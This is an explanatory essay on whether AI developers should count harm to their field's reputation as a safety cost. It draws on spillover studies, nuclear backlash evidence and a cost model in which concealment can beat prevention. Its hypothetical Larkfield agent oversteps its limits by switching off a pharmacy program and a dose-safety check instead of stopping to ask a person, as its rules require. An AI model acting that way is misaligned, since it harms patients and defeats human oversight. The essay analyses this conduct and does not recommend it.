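# Should AI developers count reputational harm to their field as a safety cost?

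## What does it mean to count harm to the field as a safety cost?

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system hurts someone, the public and lawmakers may turn against AI systems in general, including those of companies not involved in the accident. *Harm to the field* is the loss of trust, funding, permission or use that all developers of a technology suffer because of what one of them did. AI developers already spend money and staff time on preventing injuries. Whether they should also weigh harm to the field, and in which decisions, is an open question in AI governance.

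Larkfield, an imaginary company, sells an AI agent, a system that carries out computer tasks with little supervision. Hospitals use it to install software updates. One night a pharmacy program blocks an update. Larkfield's rules require the agent to stop and ask a person, but it switches the program off instead, which also disables the check that warns nurses about dangerous doses. The check stays off in twelve hospitals for nine hours. Two patients receive overdoses and spend weeks in intensive care, and the hospitals spend $3 million on repairs.

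### From the event to its effects on people

At first only the hospitals know that something failed, and they may suspect an ordinary software fault. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the path into a public incident database as a funnel. Someone has to recognise the harm as an AI failure, a record has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's scope. Sudden, dramatic harm in a regulated sector is likely to get through, unlike slow or diffuse harm. Larkfield's case is the first kind. A nurse talks to a newspaper, investigators trace the fault to the agent, and the whole country knows within a week.

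Most readers of the story have never heard of Larkfield, but they have heard of AI agents, and some conclude that hospitals should not use any. This spread of blame or distrust from the responsible developer to others in the same field is called *spillover*. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, explain how an event with modest physical damage can cause spillover. News media, activists, public agencies and personal networks pass on information about the event and strengthen or weaken it. How people interpret and respond to this information then leads to secondary effects such as new regulation, more expensive insurance and lower acceptance of other technologies. The paper compares the spread to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond, which reach the victims first, then the company, and in more extreme cases the rest of the industry.

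How far an event's effects spread depends partly on what it seems to reveal about future danger, which Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value. A train wreck can kill many people and disturb few others, because people think they understand trains. A small accident in a nuclear reactor can alarm far more people if it suggests that nobody understands or controls the risk. Public reaction to an AI agent that ignored an instruction to stop would probably be more like the reaction to the reactor accident.

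Six weeks after the overdoses, legislators suspend the use of AI agents in all hospitals for two years. Harm to the field takes effect through a *backlash*, which is a public, political or legal reaction against a technology. Burns et al. describe in general terms how, after a mishap, the media and the public press policy makers for tighter regulation, which can cost a firm or a whole industry a great deal.

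The chain ends with harm to people again. The suspension also switches off a rival's agent that had been catching dangerous drug combinations doctors overlooked, and some patients it would have protected come to harm. An article in Just Security similarly argues that Germany's nuclear reactor closures after the Fukushima accident left the country more dependent on Russian fossil fuels. But the suspension could also protect patients if other agents share Larkfield's fault, and the size of the industry's losses doesn't show whether patients end up better or worse off.

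### Direct harm, reputation and harm to the field

*Direct harm* is the injury, death, damage or loss that an incident itself causes, which here means the two overdoses and the $3 million. Harm to Larkfield's reputation consists of customers cancelling contracts and investors selling their stakes. Harm to the field includes the rival's lost hospital business and perhaps the lost funding for a university trial of a third agent.

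The second and third are easy to confuse because both involve lost trust. In *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of failures of language-model applications, damaged reputation was the most common harm to the organisation that deployed the application, ahead of legal liability and financial loss. About a fifth of the reputational cases had severe consequences, often the withdrawal of the system. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* (2026) describes a different risk, quoting the prospectus of SpaceX, the rocket company that also develops AI. SpaceX warns that governments may restrict or prohibit the use of AI if people come to see it as "significantly disruptive to society". Such restrictions could harm SpaceX even if another developer had caused all the alarm.

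Small changes to the Larkfield case show that direct harm, harm to Larkfield and harm to the field need not occur together. If the hospitals blame a network failure and nobody ever traces the fault to the agent, the patients suffer just as much, but Larkfield and its rivals lose nothing. If the agent leaves the pharmacy alone but sends insulting messages to patients, and newspapers print them, there is little direct harm, but Larkfield's customers may move to the rival, which gains. If a pharmacist notices the disabled check after six minutes, before any patient receives a wrong dose, nobody is injured, but legislators who hear that an agent ignored an order to stop may still suspend all such agents, which would do heavy damage to the field.

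A safety failure can also hurt competitors who at first expect to gain from it. Kasperson and colleagues describe how French cheesemakers initially welcomed a Swiss recall of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, then fell by more than 25%.

The field's loss can also be many times Larkfield's, which cannot exceed what the company is worth. *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* (2018), from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that the first people to work on a neglected problem have a disproportionate influence on their field's reputation. If so, a small early company can do damage out of proportion to its size. Because most of the loss falls on other developers, each developer has too little reason of its own to prevent it. For this reason, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats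 avoiding an "AI Three Mile Island", named after the 1979 American reactor accident, as a collective action problem.

### What counting a cost involves

A developer that counts reputational harm to its field as a safety cost includes that harm when deciding how much to spend on avoiding an event. A company that treats the same harm as a business risk can respond with insurance, lobbying or advertising. Calling it a safety cost makes it a reason for safeguards, as injuries are.

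The French electricity company EDF proposed to rank possible safety improvements to its reactors by multiplying the cost of an accident by how much the improvement would reduce its probability, then dividing by the price of the improvement. The French nuclear safety institute then had to work out what an accident costs. IRSN (2014), the institute's account of its method, objects to earlier estimates that counted only the consequences of radiation. Those estimates assigned no cost to an accident that caused no contamination, regardless of its later effects on tourism or other reactors. Leaving out an effect because it is hard to measure amounts to valuing it at zero, which leads a company or a country to spend too little on prevention.

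IRSN estimated that a model "severe" accident, with fairly limited releases of radioactivity, would cost about €120 billion. That total includes €9 billion in offsite radiological costs, €50 billion in lost sales of French food, tourism and other exports, and €44 billion from closing the country's other reactors earlier than planned. These estimates come from scenarios, and some of the inputs are rough. IRSN got the €44 billion by halving its figure for a much larger accident, because it had no simple scenario for the smaller one. It also concedes that there is no limit to how far a cost can be overestimated, whereas it can't be underestimated by more than its full value.

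The same arithmetic works for Larkfield. Suppose that a second approval step for changes to clinical software costs $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of the pharmacy incident from 3% to 1%. The step pays for itself if

reduction in probability × total loss > cost of the precaution.

Put the direct harm at $20 million, the harm to Larkfield's reputation at $20 million and the harm to the field at $60 million. Then:

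- direct harm alone: 0.02 × $20 million = $0.4 million
- with Larkfield's reputation: 0.02 × $40 million = $0.8 million
- with harm to the field as well: 0.02 × $100 million = $2 million

Larkfield buys the approval step only if it counts harm to the field. The numbers are made up, and the $60 million would be the hardest to defend. If hospitals spend the money they save on ordinary software from another supplier, part of the AI industry's loss is that supplier's income. The figure should also be reduced to account for any overdoses that the suspension prevents.

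Adding two amounts in one currency does not show that they matter equally. IRSN itself observes that the radiological costs involve human suffering in a way that the economic ones do not. A cost of €65 billion for replacement electricity, spread over ten years, comes to about €100 per person per year in France, which few people would compare with getting cancer or losing a home.

A regulator has already given backlash its own name. *Understanding and responding to societal concerns*, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, uses "societal concerns" for risks that could provoke a "socio-political response" and have repercussions for the institutions responsible for protecting people. Its examples are nuclear power, railway travel and genetic modification. Those institutions are Parliament and the government, whereas a developer that counts harm to the field is counting harm to an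 industry that includes its own business.

### Three decisions

Harm to the field could enter a developer's reasoning at three points, and its effect differs at each.

One decision is how much precaution to take. Larkfield faces it before anything has gone wrong, and the approval step is one example. Here, a larger estimate of harm to the field can only be a reason for more precaution.

Another is the choice of which risks to work on first. Many developers set this out in a *safety framework*, a published document saying which risks they track and what they will do about them. Suppose Larkfield's engineers have time this year to fix either the pharmacy fault or a fault in a triage tool that rates older patients as less urgent than they are. The two faults are equally likely to cause harm. The triage fault has an expected direct harm of $30 million and almost no chance of reaching the news.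 It comes first if Larkfield counts only direct harm. If Larkfield also counts the pharmacy fault's $60 million of harm to the field, the pharmacy fault comes first, and older patients wait another year for a fix. This reordering follows a pattern because, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, harms to well-resourced and vocal victims are the most likely to surface, and harms to marginalised or remote populations are the least likely.

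The remaining choice, whether to report or disclose the overdoses, comes after they have happened, when spending on approval steps can no longer prevent them. Most of the harm to the field has not happened yet, and its size depends on who finds out. The $60 million that was a reason to prevent the overdoses can therefore become a reason to keep quiet about them.

A developer can therefore count harm to the field in one of these decisions and leave it out of another without contradicting itself. Larkfield might use the $60 million to justify its approval step, ignore it when ranking faults, and forbid its lawyers to mention it in a notice to the regulator.

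### Reports, disclosures and near misses

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that writers on AI governance use "reporting", "sharing" and "disclosure" interchangeably, and proposed separating them. Under its proposal, reporting goes from one party to a single institution responsible for oversight, while disclosure goes from one party to many. Below, a *report* is an account of an incident given to a regulator or a confidential body, and a *disclosure* is one given to the public.

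Larkfield can do either without the other. A full report to a health regulator that keeps the file confidential may lead to a fix without any headlines, while a vague press release may make headlines without teaching anyone anything. *Concealment* means knowingly withholding an incident, or a material part of it, from those entitled to know, so not all silence is concealment. If Larkfield tells the regulator and the twelve hospitals everything but issues no press release, it has concealed the incident only if the public was entitled to hear of it. If it tells the hospitals that "a network fault" disabled the dose check, it has concealed the cause from its own customers.

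"Disclosure" has yet another meaning in financial filings. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares AI incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator. It treats an incident as "previously disclosed" if a filing already in force named that type of risk, even if the company described no specific event.

Here, an *incident* is an event in which a system caused harm or acted outside the limits set for it. A *near miss* is an incident that could have caused serious harm but did not, as in the version of the story where the pharmacist notices in time. Wei and Heim also count near misses as incidents, but the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* reserves "AI incidents" for actual harms and calls potential dangers "AI hazards".

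*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules and shows that the choice of definition has legal consequences. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has occurred. If the Act covers Larkfield's agent, the overdoses would require a notice within 15 days, or within 10 if a patient died. The six-minute version would probably require none. California's law, whose definition New York has adopted, covers events that hurt nobody only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An agent that openly switches off a pharmacy program would not meet that condition.

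For many near misses, the law lets the developer decide whether to report them, and near misses may make up most of what there is to report. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from medicine that near misses are up to 300 times as common as events that cause harm. No comparable count exists for AI.

### When the facts justify a backlash

A backlash is *justified* to the extent that the facts support both the reason for it and the range of products it targets. If investigators find that every hospital agent on the market can override an order to stop, the legislators who suspended them all were right about the danger and about which agents posed it. If the fault instead lay in a setting that only Larkfield used, the legislators suspended the rival's agent because of a false belief about the rival.

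An awkward intermediate case is one in which the rival's agent is safe but the rival has never let outsiders test it. The facts don't justify suspending the agent, but legislators who know only what the public knows have good reason to suspend it.

IRSN makes a similar distinction in its accounts. It counts farm produce that exceeds contamination limits as a radiological cost, and refusal to buy produce that is fit to eat as an image cost, which it attributes to "more or less unfounded fears". Both are included in the total because the farmer loses money either way. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) argues that the public has grounds for concern about AI, citing documented privacy risks, biased algorithms and security breaches. The SpaceX prospectus discusses only how people perceive AI, not whether they are right.

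Kasperson and colleagues would disagree with part of this. They argue that social responses help determine what the risk is, so there is no "true" risk to compare with a "distorted" public one. They also say that some public judgements depart from formal reasoning, while others express legitimate concerns that technical analysis leaves out, such as whether people chose the risk and whether those in charge managed it fairly. A count of injuries therefore can't be the only test. Larkfield's patients never agreed to let an agent control the dose check, and their anger could be justified even if human technicians made such mistakes more often. But whether the rival's agent shares the fault is still a factual question that engineers can answer.

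The meaning of the $60 million depends on whether the rival's agent has the same fault as Larkfield's. If the agent is sound, the rival's patients lose a useful safeguard and get nothing in return. If it has the fault, the cancelled contracts still hurt the rival but make its patients safer.

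## Does one accident damage a whole field, and does that damage hurt people?

In the Larkfield story, hospitals lost a rival's agent that may have had nothing wrong with it. Such harm belongs in a safety calculation only if blame spreads from one developer to others and the backlash leaves people worse off. There is good evidence that blame spreads, though most measured effects are modest. The evidence that backlash causes deaths comes mainly from nuclear power and is harder to apply to AI.

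### Why buyers distrust a company that did nothing

A hospital manager who reads about Larkfield can't look inside the rival's agent. Suppose she considers two possibilities. Either the industry is careful, and 10% of hospital agents can override an order to stop, or it is careless, and 50% can. She is 80% confident that it is careful, so she puts the chance that the rival's agent has the fault at

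0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%.

Then she learns that Larkfield's agent has the fault. A careless industry makes that discovery five times as likely, so her confidence in a careful industry drops to 44%. The chance that the rival's agent has the fault rises to

0.44 × 10% + 0.56 × 50% ≈ 32%.

The rival has done nothing wrong, and the manager has reasoned correctly. If she could test the rival's agent thoroughly herself, she wouldn't have to guess about it from Larkfield's.

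In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, the economist Jean Tirole (1996) models how this kind of guessing affects behaviour. Outsiders see each group member's record only imperfectly, so they also judge members by how the group has behaved in the past. Some members are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest do whatever benefits them most. These opportunists gain from a clean record only if outsiders reward it with better work. Once the group has a bad name, outsiders keep valuable work away from all its members, so a clean record gains the opportunists little. They then cheat, which confirms the outsiders' distrust.

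In Tirole's model, a group with a bad reputation could have stayed mostly honest if it had started with a good one. Newcomers can therefore suffer for what he calls the "original sin of their elders" long after the elders have left.

The model is theoretical and describes individuals inside an organisation. But if AI companies behaved the same way, spillover could lead to injuries even if legislators did nothing. A rival that expects hospitals to distrust every agent, whatever precautions the rival takes, would have less reason to pay for a second approval step.

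Management scholars later applied the idea to whole industries. King, Lenox and Barnett (2002) called an industry's shared good name a "reputation commons", by analogy with a shared pasture that any farmer using it can ruin. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, explain that such a commons exists only where one firm's actions change how people judge the others.

Firms can also share a punishment without sharing a bad reputation. The US government could not work out which chemical firms had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee towards the clean-up. A careful firm had to pay even if nobody thought any worse of it. Better records of who dumped what might have helped such a firm, but better publicity would not have.

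### What investors did after accidents

Share prices show spillover quickly, because investors who expect new rules or lost customers sell within days. Barnett and King list several early studies that measured this effect. After a drug company recalled a product, a portfolio of 50 rival companies' shares fell by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more value than the company that issued the recall. Makers of over-the-counter medicines lost $4.06 billion in value after someone tampered with Tylenol, a painkiller, and killed several people.

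Hill and Schneeweis (1983) found that a portfolio of all American electric utilities lost value after the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, so one company's reactor had cost other companies' shareholders money. The overall fall doesn't show whether investors marked down every utility or only those that owned reactors.

Barnett and King's study follows the American chemical industry for two decades. In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Five years later the industry's trade association started Responsible Care, a programme of safety and outreach codes that its members had to join. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes it as a response to the public's poor opinion of the industry. Barnett and King wanted to know whether spillover grew after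 Bhopal and shrank after the programme began.

They searched newspapers for accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, and found 359 candidates. They dropped those with missing details, those that injured nobody, those that coincided with other company news, and Bhopal itself, which left 92. For each accident they looked at the shares of the other firms in a sample of 735 with chemical operations. They calculated how far each share strayed from its expected path:

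abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return).

Here *a* and *b* describe how the share had moved with the market over roughly the previous 250 trading days. Adding up the abnormal returns over five days gives the effect of the accident.

The firms responsible lost an average of 1.01% of their value. Other firms with a plant in the same narrow branch of the industry lost about 0.15% after an accident with a typical number of injuries, and a further 0.83% if an employee died. But across all pairs of firms and accidents, the average return was slightly positive, at 0.14%, so investors seem to have distinguished makers of similar products from the wider chemical industry.

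Before Bhopal, a typical accident cost other firms in the same branch about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care in 1989, it cost them about 1.1%, and afterwards almost nothing. Bhopal seems to have made the industry more vulnerable to later accidents, including small ones. However, only about 4% of the observations come from before Bhopal, which probably means a handful of accidents. The fall after 1989 is based on much more data. Barnett and King checked whether memories of Bhopal had faded and found no significant sign of it.

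Unexpectedly, Responsible Care reduced the losses that a member's accident caused other firms, whether or not they belonged to the programme. Members got no extra protection from accidents at other firms. Lenox's *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (2006) examines why firms would pay for something that also benefits outsiders. He found that ten years of data from the chemical industry were better explained by firms wanting to keep a generally useful institution alive than by their wanting private advantages.

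Yet several earlier studies had found that members of Responsible Care did not cut their pollution any faster than other firms. Barnett and King think the programme worked through communication. Members held thousands of plant tours and told their neighbours about the dangers before anything went wrong, and the association coordinated what members said after an accident. The study did not measure this communication directly. If the explanation is right, an industry can greatly reduce harm to the field without making its plants safer. A developer that tracks only harm to the field could therefore conclude that its product had become safer when the public had only become calmer.

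The explanation also gives some support to openness about risks, because people learn less from an accident they already knew was possible. A city manager quoted in the study had toured an Exxon plant and still expected accidents, but said the company's honesty mattered to him.

### Experiments with failing algorithms

The evidence on chemical firms comes from a different industry, and investors aren't typical of the public. Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people extend blame from one AI system to another.

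In one experiment in *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023), participants read a news article about Tammy Dobbs, a disabled woman in Arkansas whose care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half read that a person had. They then rated how likely a different algorithm, or a different person, was to get such calculations wrong in Kentucky. The average rating on a seven-point scale was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was also about half a point in a nationally representative sample and among people with a background in technology.

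To test whether the gap came from an existing belief that algorithms make more mistakes, the researchers told everyone in a further experiment that 35 to 40% of unemployment benefit calculations are inaccurate. The gap remained (5.44 against 4.77), and participants' scores on a test of knowledge about algorithms made no difference to it. Participants thought that algorithms resembled one another more than people do, and this belief statistically accounted for most of the gap. When the researchers told participants that the systems had little in common, the gap disappeared. Longoni and colleagues point out that different agencies build or buy their systems separately, so the belief that the systems are alike is often wrong.

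These experiments show that one algorithm's failure counts against another algorithm more than one clerk's failure counts against another clerk, but not how much trust the second algorithm lost. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) could measure that loss because it included a control group that read about ordinary behaviour.

The experiment used a story about an office assistant, either human or AI, who deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for unfinished work. In the control version, the assistant downloaded ordinary software. Participants rated how likely the assistant, and others like it, were to do various wrong things. On a seven-point scale, ratings rose from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbot assistants in general and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human assistants. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

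The second experiment named the assistant Ezal and asked participants how prone to wrongdoing AIs and humans are in general. Reading about Ezal's misbehavior raised the rating for AIs from 2.51 to 3.61 when Ezal was an AI, but barely changed the rating for humans when Ezal was a human (4.15 against 4.05). This asymmetry is the "double standard" of the title. Even after reading about the misbehaving AI, participants thought AIs less prone to wrongdoing than humans.

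Later work points the same way:

- Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, studied people who used several algorithms in turn, and found that one algorithm's poor performance made them less willing to use unrelated ones.
- Cha and Xiao (2025), in *Are all robo-advisors the same?*, found that investors generalise more from one automated financial adviser to others than they do between human advisers. They generalise from success as well as from failure.
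- Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments for *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* and again found that people generalise more from AI errors than from human ones. They attribute this to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes.

The two proposed explanations suggest different remedies. If people think that all AI systems are alike, a rival can protect itself by showing how its product differs. If they think that AI never learns, the company that failed would do better to show what it has fixed, which is hard to do without admitting that something went wrong. Cha and Xiao's result also means that counting only the damage from failures is incomplete, because each developer's successes raise trust in its competitors too.

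Distrust can also spread from one use of a system to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI on grammar, travel plans and questions about images. When people's estimates of the AI's accuracy were 10 points higher at the end of one task, they were 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Within each task, people revised their estimates only about half as much as the evidence warranted. An AI failure at a pharmacy could thus reduce trust in the same company's scheduling tool, but people with long experience of a reliable product may lose less trust in it after a single bad story.

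In all these experiments, participants gave their ratings soon after reading about or seeing a failure, and nobody asked them again a month later. The experiments also left out the demonstration, security review and price negotiation that come before a hospital chooses its software. They make it very plausible that one failure lowers opinions of AI in general, but they don't show how much business or permission the field would lose.

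### Deaths after reactor closures

An industry's loss of business does not necessarily harm people's health. The best attempts to connect the two concern the reactors that closed after the Fukushima accident of March 2011.

By May 2012 every reactor in Japan had stopped. Power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead and raised their prices, by as much as 38% in some regions. Prices rose most where companies had relied most on nuclear power. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) used these differences to estimate how far the increases reduced electricity use and, in turn, raised deaths in very cold weather, when heating protects health. Their estimate was at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. They concluded that higher electricity prices had killed more people than the accident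 itself.

Most of the harm from Germany's nuclear phase-out came from air pollution. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) trained a statistical model on hourly records from power plants to estimate what each plant would have produced if the closed reactors had kept running. Coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. In the working paper, they estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and that the total cost was about $12 billion a year. The version published in 2022 gave a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion, still mostly from deaths. The economists argue that a government would have to overestimate the danger of a nuclear accident considerably to think the closures worthwhile.

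Both estimates compare what happened with a world that nobody observed, and public fear did not cause all of the difference. Germany had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002. A later government extended the reactors' lives in 2010 and reversed that decision after Fukushima, so some of the closures would have happened eventually even without the accident. Japan could have subsidised heating for people who couldn't afford it. Some of its reactors also needed better protection against earthquakes and tsunamis, and the price study does not include the benefit of any accidents that closing them may have prevented.

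Even with generous allowances for all this, it is hard to reach an estimate of zero deaths. A backlash can kill people who may be far from the accident and unaware of any connection to it.

The same reasoning applies to AI only if the product already does more good than whatever replaces it. Economists could calculate the German figure because they knew how much coal the country burned and roughly how many people coal smoke kills. In the Larkfield case, someone would have to know how many dangerous drug combinations the rival's agent caught and how many of those a pharmacist would have caught without it. No such figures exist for most AI products. Suspending a coding assistant would probably cost money and delay work, with any effect on health too small or too remote to detect.

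### The cost of waiting for a safer car

Autonomous vehicles are the AI product for which researchers have tried hardest to count the deaths that delay could cause. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation compared allowing the cars onto a country's roads when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They ran 500 scenarios that varied how fast people adopt the cars and how fast the cars improve. Early admission saved more lives in nearly all of them, and over several decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

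Waiting for much safer autonomous cars can lead to more deaths in the meantime, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year, and autonomous cars take over a tenth of the driving, which would otherwise account for 4,000 of those deaths. Cars that are 10% safer would save 400 lives a year, and cars that are 90% safer would save 3,600. If the country waits for the safer cars, 400 more people die each year until they arrive. The country also loses driving experience that might have helped the cars improve sooner.

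The calculation supports the claim that excessive caution leads to deaths, whether the caution comes from a regulator or a frightened public. But it can also support caution by developers. Cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers still kill people, and any of those deaths could set off a backlash, as the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, threatened to do in 2018. If a crash in the early fleet delays the 90% safer cars by one year, 3,600 more people die, as many as the early fleet would save in nine years. So how much starting early helps depends partly on how the public reacts to the first deaths, which nobody knows how to predict.

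The result also depends on the cars being 10% safer. A company may believe its own cars are, but the public can't check this without crash reports. People who don't take the company's word for it are in the same position as the hospital manager with her two possible industries.

### Does backlash get the blame for too much?

Three Mile Island is the standard example of an accident that stopped an industry. Barnett and King, writing in 2008, say that the public concern it caused was so deep that American regulators had not approved a new nuclear plant since. The orders give a different impression. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, the year before the accident. Demand for electricity had grown more slowly than they expected after the 1973 oil crisis, while building costs and interest rates had risen. The accident probably led to cancellations and made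 the remaining projects slower and more expensive. But it hit an industry whose customers had already mostly stopped buying, and anyone who attributes the whole decline to fear will overestimate what fear can do. (The regulator did approve new reactors in 2012.)

Gene therapy, which also slowed after a death, raises the same problem. When a field has technical or financial trouble and then an accident, people remember the accident rather than the trouble.

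Backlash has made some things safer, too. Two years after Bhopal, the US Congress passed a law that requires companies to tell communities about the dangerous chemicals they store and release. After Three Mile Island, nuclear companies feared for their industry, so they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Anyone who counts only the harms of backlash would record the law and the inspections as pure losses, even if they prevented another disaster.

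Some researchers who worry about catastrophic risks from AI think developers are building more capable systems faster than anyone can learn to control them. In their view, a backlash that slows development gives people more time to learn, so harm to the field could benefit everyone else. A developer that accepts part of this argument and counts its industry's losses as a safety cost must also count the reduction in risk from slower development.

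How well the argument for slowing down works depends on what the backlash slows. A two-year ban on hospital agents would remove a product that may be useful, but companies could still train more powerful models, the suspected source of catastrophic risk. A developer might even move its idle staff to that work. A rule requiring outside tests before a company trains a much stronger model would address the risk more directly. Legislators who react to an accident usually begin with the product in the news, so the argument only weakly supports backlash in general.

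A developer that estimates how much the public loses when its industry loses sales has a conflict of interest, because the answer affects its own income. It has an incentive to weigh Germany's coal smoke more heavily than the chemical inventory.

### What Americans distrust in 2026

If incidents drive opinion of AI, preventing them protects the field, and hiding them might seem to protect it too. Surveys give some idea of whether incidents do affect opinion. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), published in August, continues a series in which Pew has asked American adults every year since 2021 how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel.

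| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the rise happened between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT brought AI to a mass audience. No AI accident comparable to Bhopal or Three Mile Island occurred in that period. The overall figure has hardly moved since then. The 2026 survey of 3,488 people has a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points, so a two-point change from the year before could easily be chance.

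Age groups have diverged since 2023. Among people aged 30 and over, concern rose mostly in the first two years of the series, but among younger adults it has kept climbing, and 55% of them are now more concerned than excited. Pew Research Center also finds that worry about job losses is rising. The prospect of looking for a first job in a market full of AI agents might explain why people in their twenties are becoming more worried while their parents are not, whereas an accident at a hospital pharmacy would not obviously explain it.

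We can't tell from the survey what causes the distrust. It measures a general feeling, and a steady national average could hide a sharp reaction to one product. After the overdoses, the share of Americans who worry about AI might rise by a single point while every hospital in the country cancels its contracts. Incidents could also have their largest effect on which policies people support. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that Americans who saw greater risks in AI were more likely to support slowing its development or banning some advanced systems. But this is a correlation, so it doesn't show that perceived risk caused the support, and the risks people perceived could include job losses as well as accidents.

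Still, the timing makes it unlikely that news of particular accidents caused most of today's concern. If people distrust AI because they expect it to take their jobs, or because someone is building a data centre near their homes, a company that hides an overdose would do very little for AI's reputation. It would protect its contracts with hospitals for as long as the secret lasts.

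## Why can the same cost encourage both prevention and concealment?

A company that wants to protect its industry's hospital contracts can either prevent overdoses or hide them. Both reduce the harm it expects its field to suffer, and hiding them may be much cheaper.

### Two ways to lower one cost

Let *p* be the chance of an incident in a given year, *D* the direct harm it would cause, *q* the chance that the public learns of it, and *R* the harm to the field if the public does. A developer that counts both kinds of harm faces

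expected cost = p(D + qR).

Only *R* is multiplied by *q*, because the direct harm doesn't depend on publicity. The formula leaves out harm to the developer's own reputation, which would be multiplied by *q* in the same way as *R*.

Suppose p = 0.10, D = 10, q = 0.8 and R = 90, with D and R in millions of dollars. The expected cost is 0.10 × (10 + 0.8 × 90) = 8.2, or $8.2 million.

Suppose a second approval step halves *p* and costs 3. It saves 4.1 when the developer counts harm to the field, so it is worth buying. It would save only 0.5 if the developer counted direct harm alone, and the developer would turn it down. So far, counting harm to the field makes patients safer.

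But suppose the developer can also spend 1 to cut *q* from 0.8 to 0.2, which saves 5.4. It might do this by putting secrecy clauses in its settlements with hospitals or by telling staff to log such failures as network faults.

| Choice | Expected cost | Price of the measure | Total | Expected direct harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.2 | 0 | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| Prevention | 4.1 | 3 | 7.1 | 0.5 |
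| Concealment | 2.8 | 1 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| Both | 1.4 | 4 | 5.4 | 0.5 |

Concealment has the lowest total cost, but it leaves patients in as much danger as doing nothing. Once *q* is down to 0.2, halving *p* saves only 1.4, which is less than the approval step costs, so a company that has become good at keeping secrets will find safety measures harder to justify.

Warning the developer that a backlash would be worse than it thinks favors secrecy, because each extra 10 in *R* adds 0.6 to the value of secrecy and only 0.4 to the value of the approval step. Prevention becomes the better choice only if secrecy gets less effective or costs more than 4.3. If twelve hospitals and a newspaper already know what happened, no amount of spending will lower *q*, so the developer can reduce its expected cost only by preventing the next incident.

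Concern for the whole field can also make concealment more attractive than self-interest does. Suppose that only a tenth of *R* falls on the developer itself, and that it ignores the rest. Secrecy would then save it 0.54 but cost 1, so it doesn't conceal incidents. It doesn't add the approval step either, which would save it 0.86. A developer that also cares about its competitors' losses has a reason to do either, and it picks the cheaper one. In practice, a selfish company may still hide an incident to protect its own name. But someone who hides an incident "for the good of the field" may be sincere, and the model gives no reason to expect that sincere people will hide less.

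A developer can also lower *q* without concealing anything, by giving the regulator and its customers a full account but issuing no press release.

### When the secret may come out

So far *R* has been the same whoever breaks the news. But people usually react worse when they find out that a company knew about an incident and kept quiet. A company that has just had an incident therefore has to weigh the smaller backlash it will certainly face if it discloses against the larger one it risks by keeping quiet.

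In a second illustrative example, disclosure costs the field 60. Hiding the incident costs the field nothing if the secret holds and 150 if it comes out, which has a chance of 0.35. The expected cost of hiding is

0.35 × 150 = 52.5,

so the company hides the incident. But its competitors then lose the chance to learn from it. A rival's agent may have the same fault, and the rival may not know. Suppose that silence adds a one-in-ten chance of a second incident somewhere else, with a total cost of 100. The lost lessons are then worth 10, hiding costs 62.5, and the company does better to disclose.

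Part of that 10 is harm to the field, because the rival's incident would also cause a backlash. A company that counts the backlash from its own incident but ignores the backlash from the next one has miscalculated even by its own standard. People will tend to make this mistake because they can easily imagine the headlines about their own incident, while nobody knows yet where the second one will happen.

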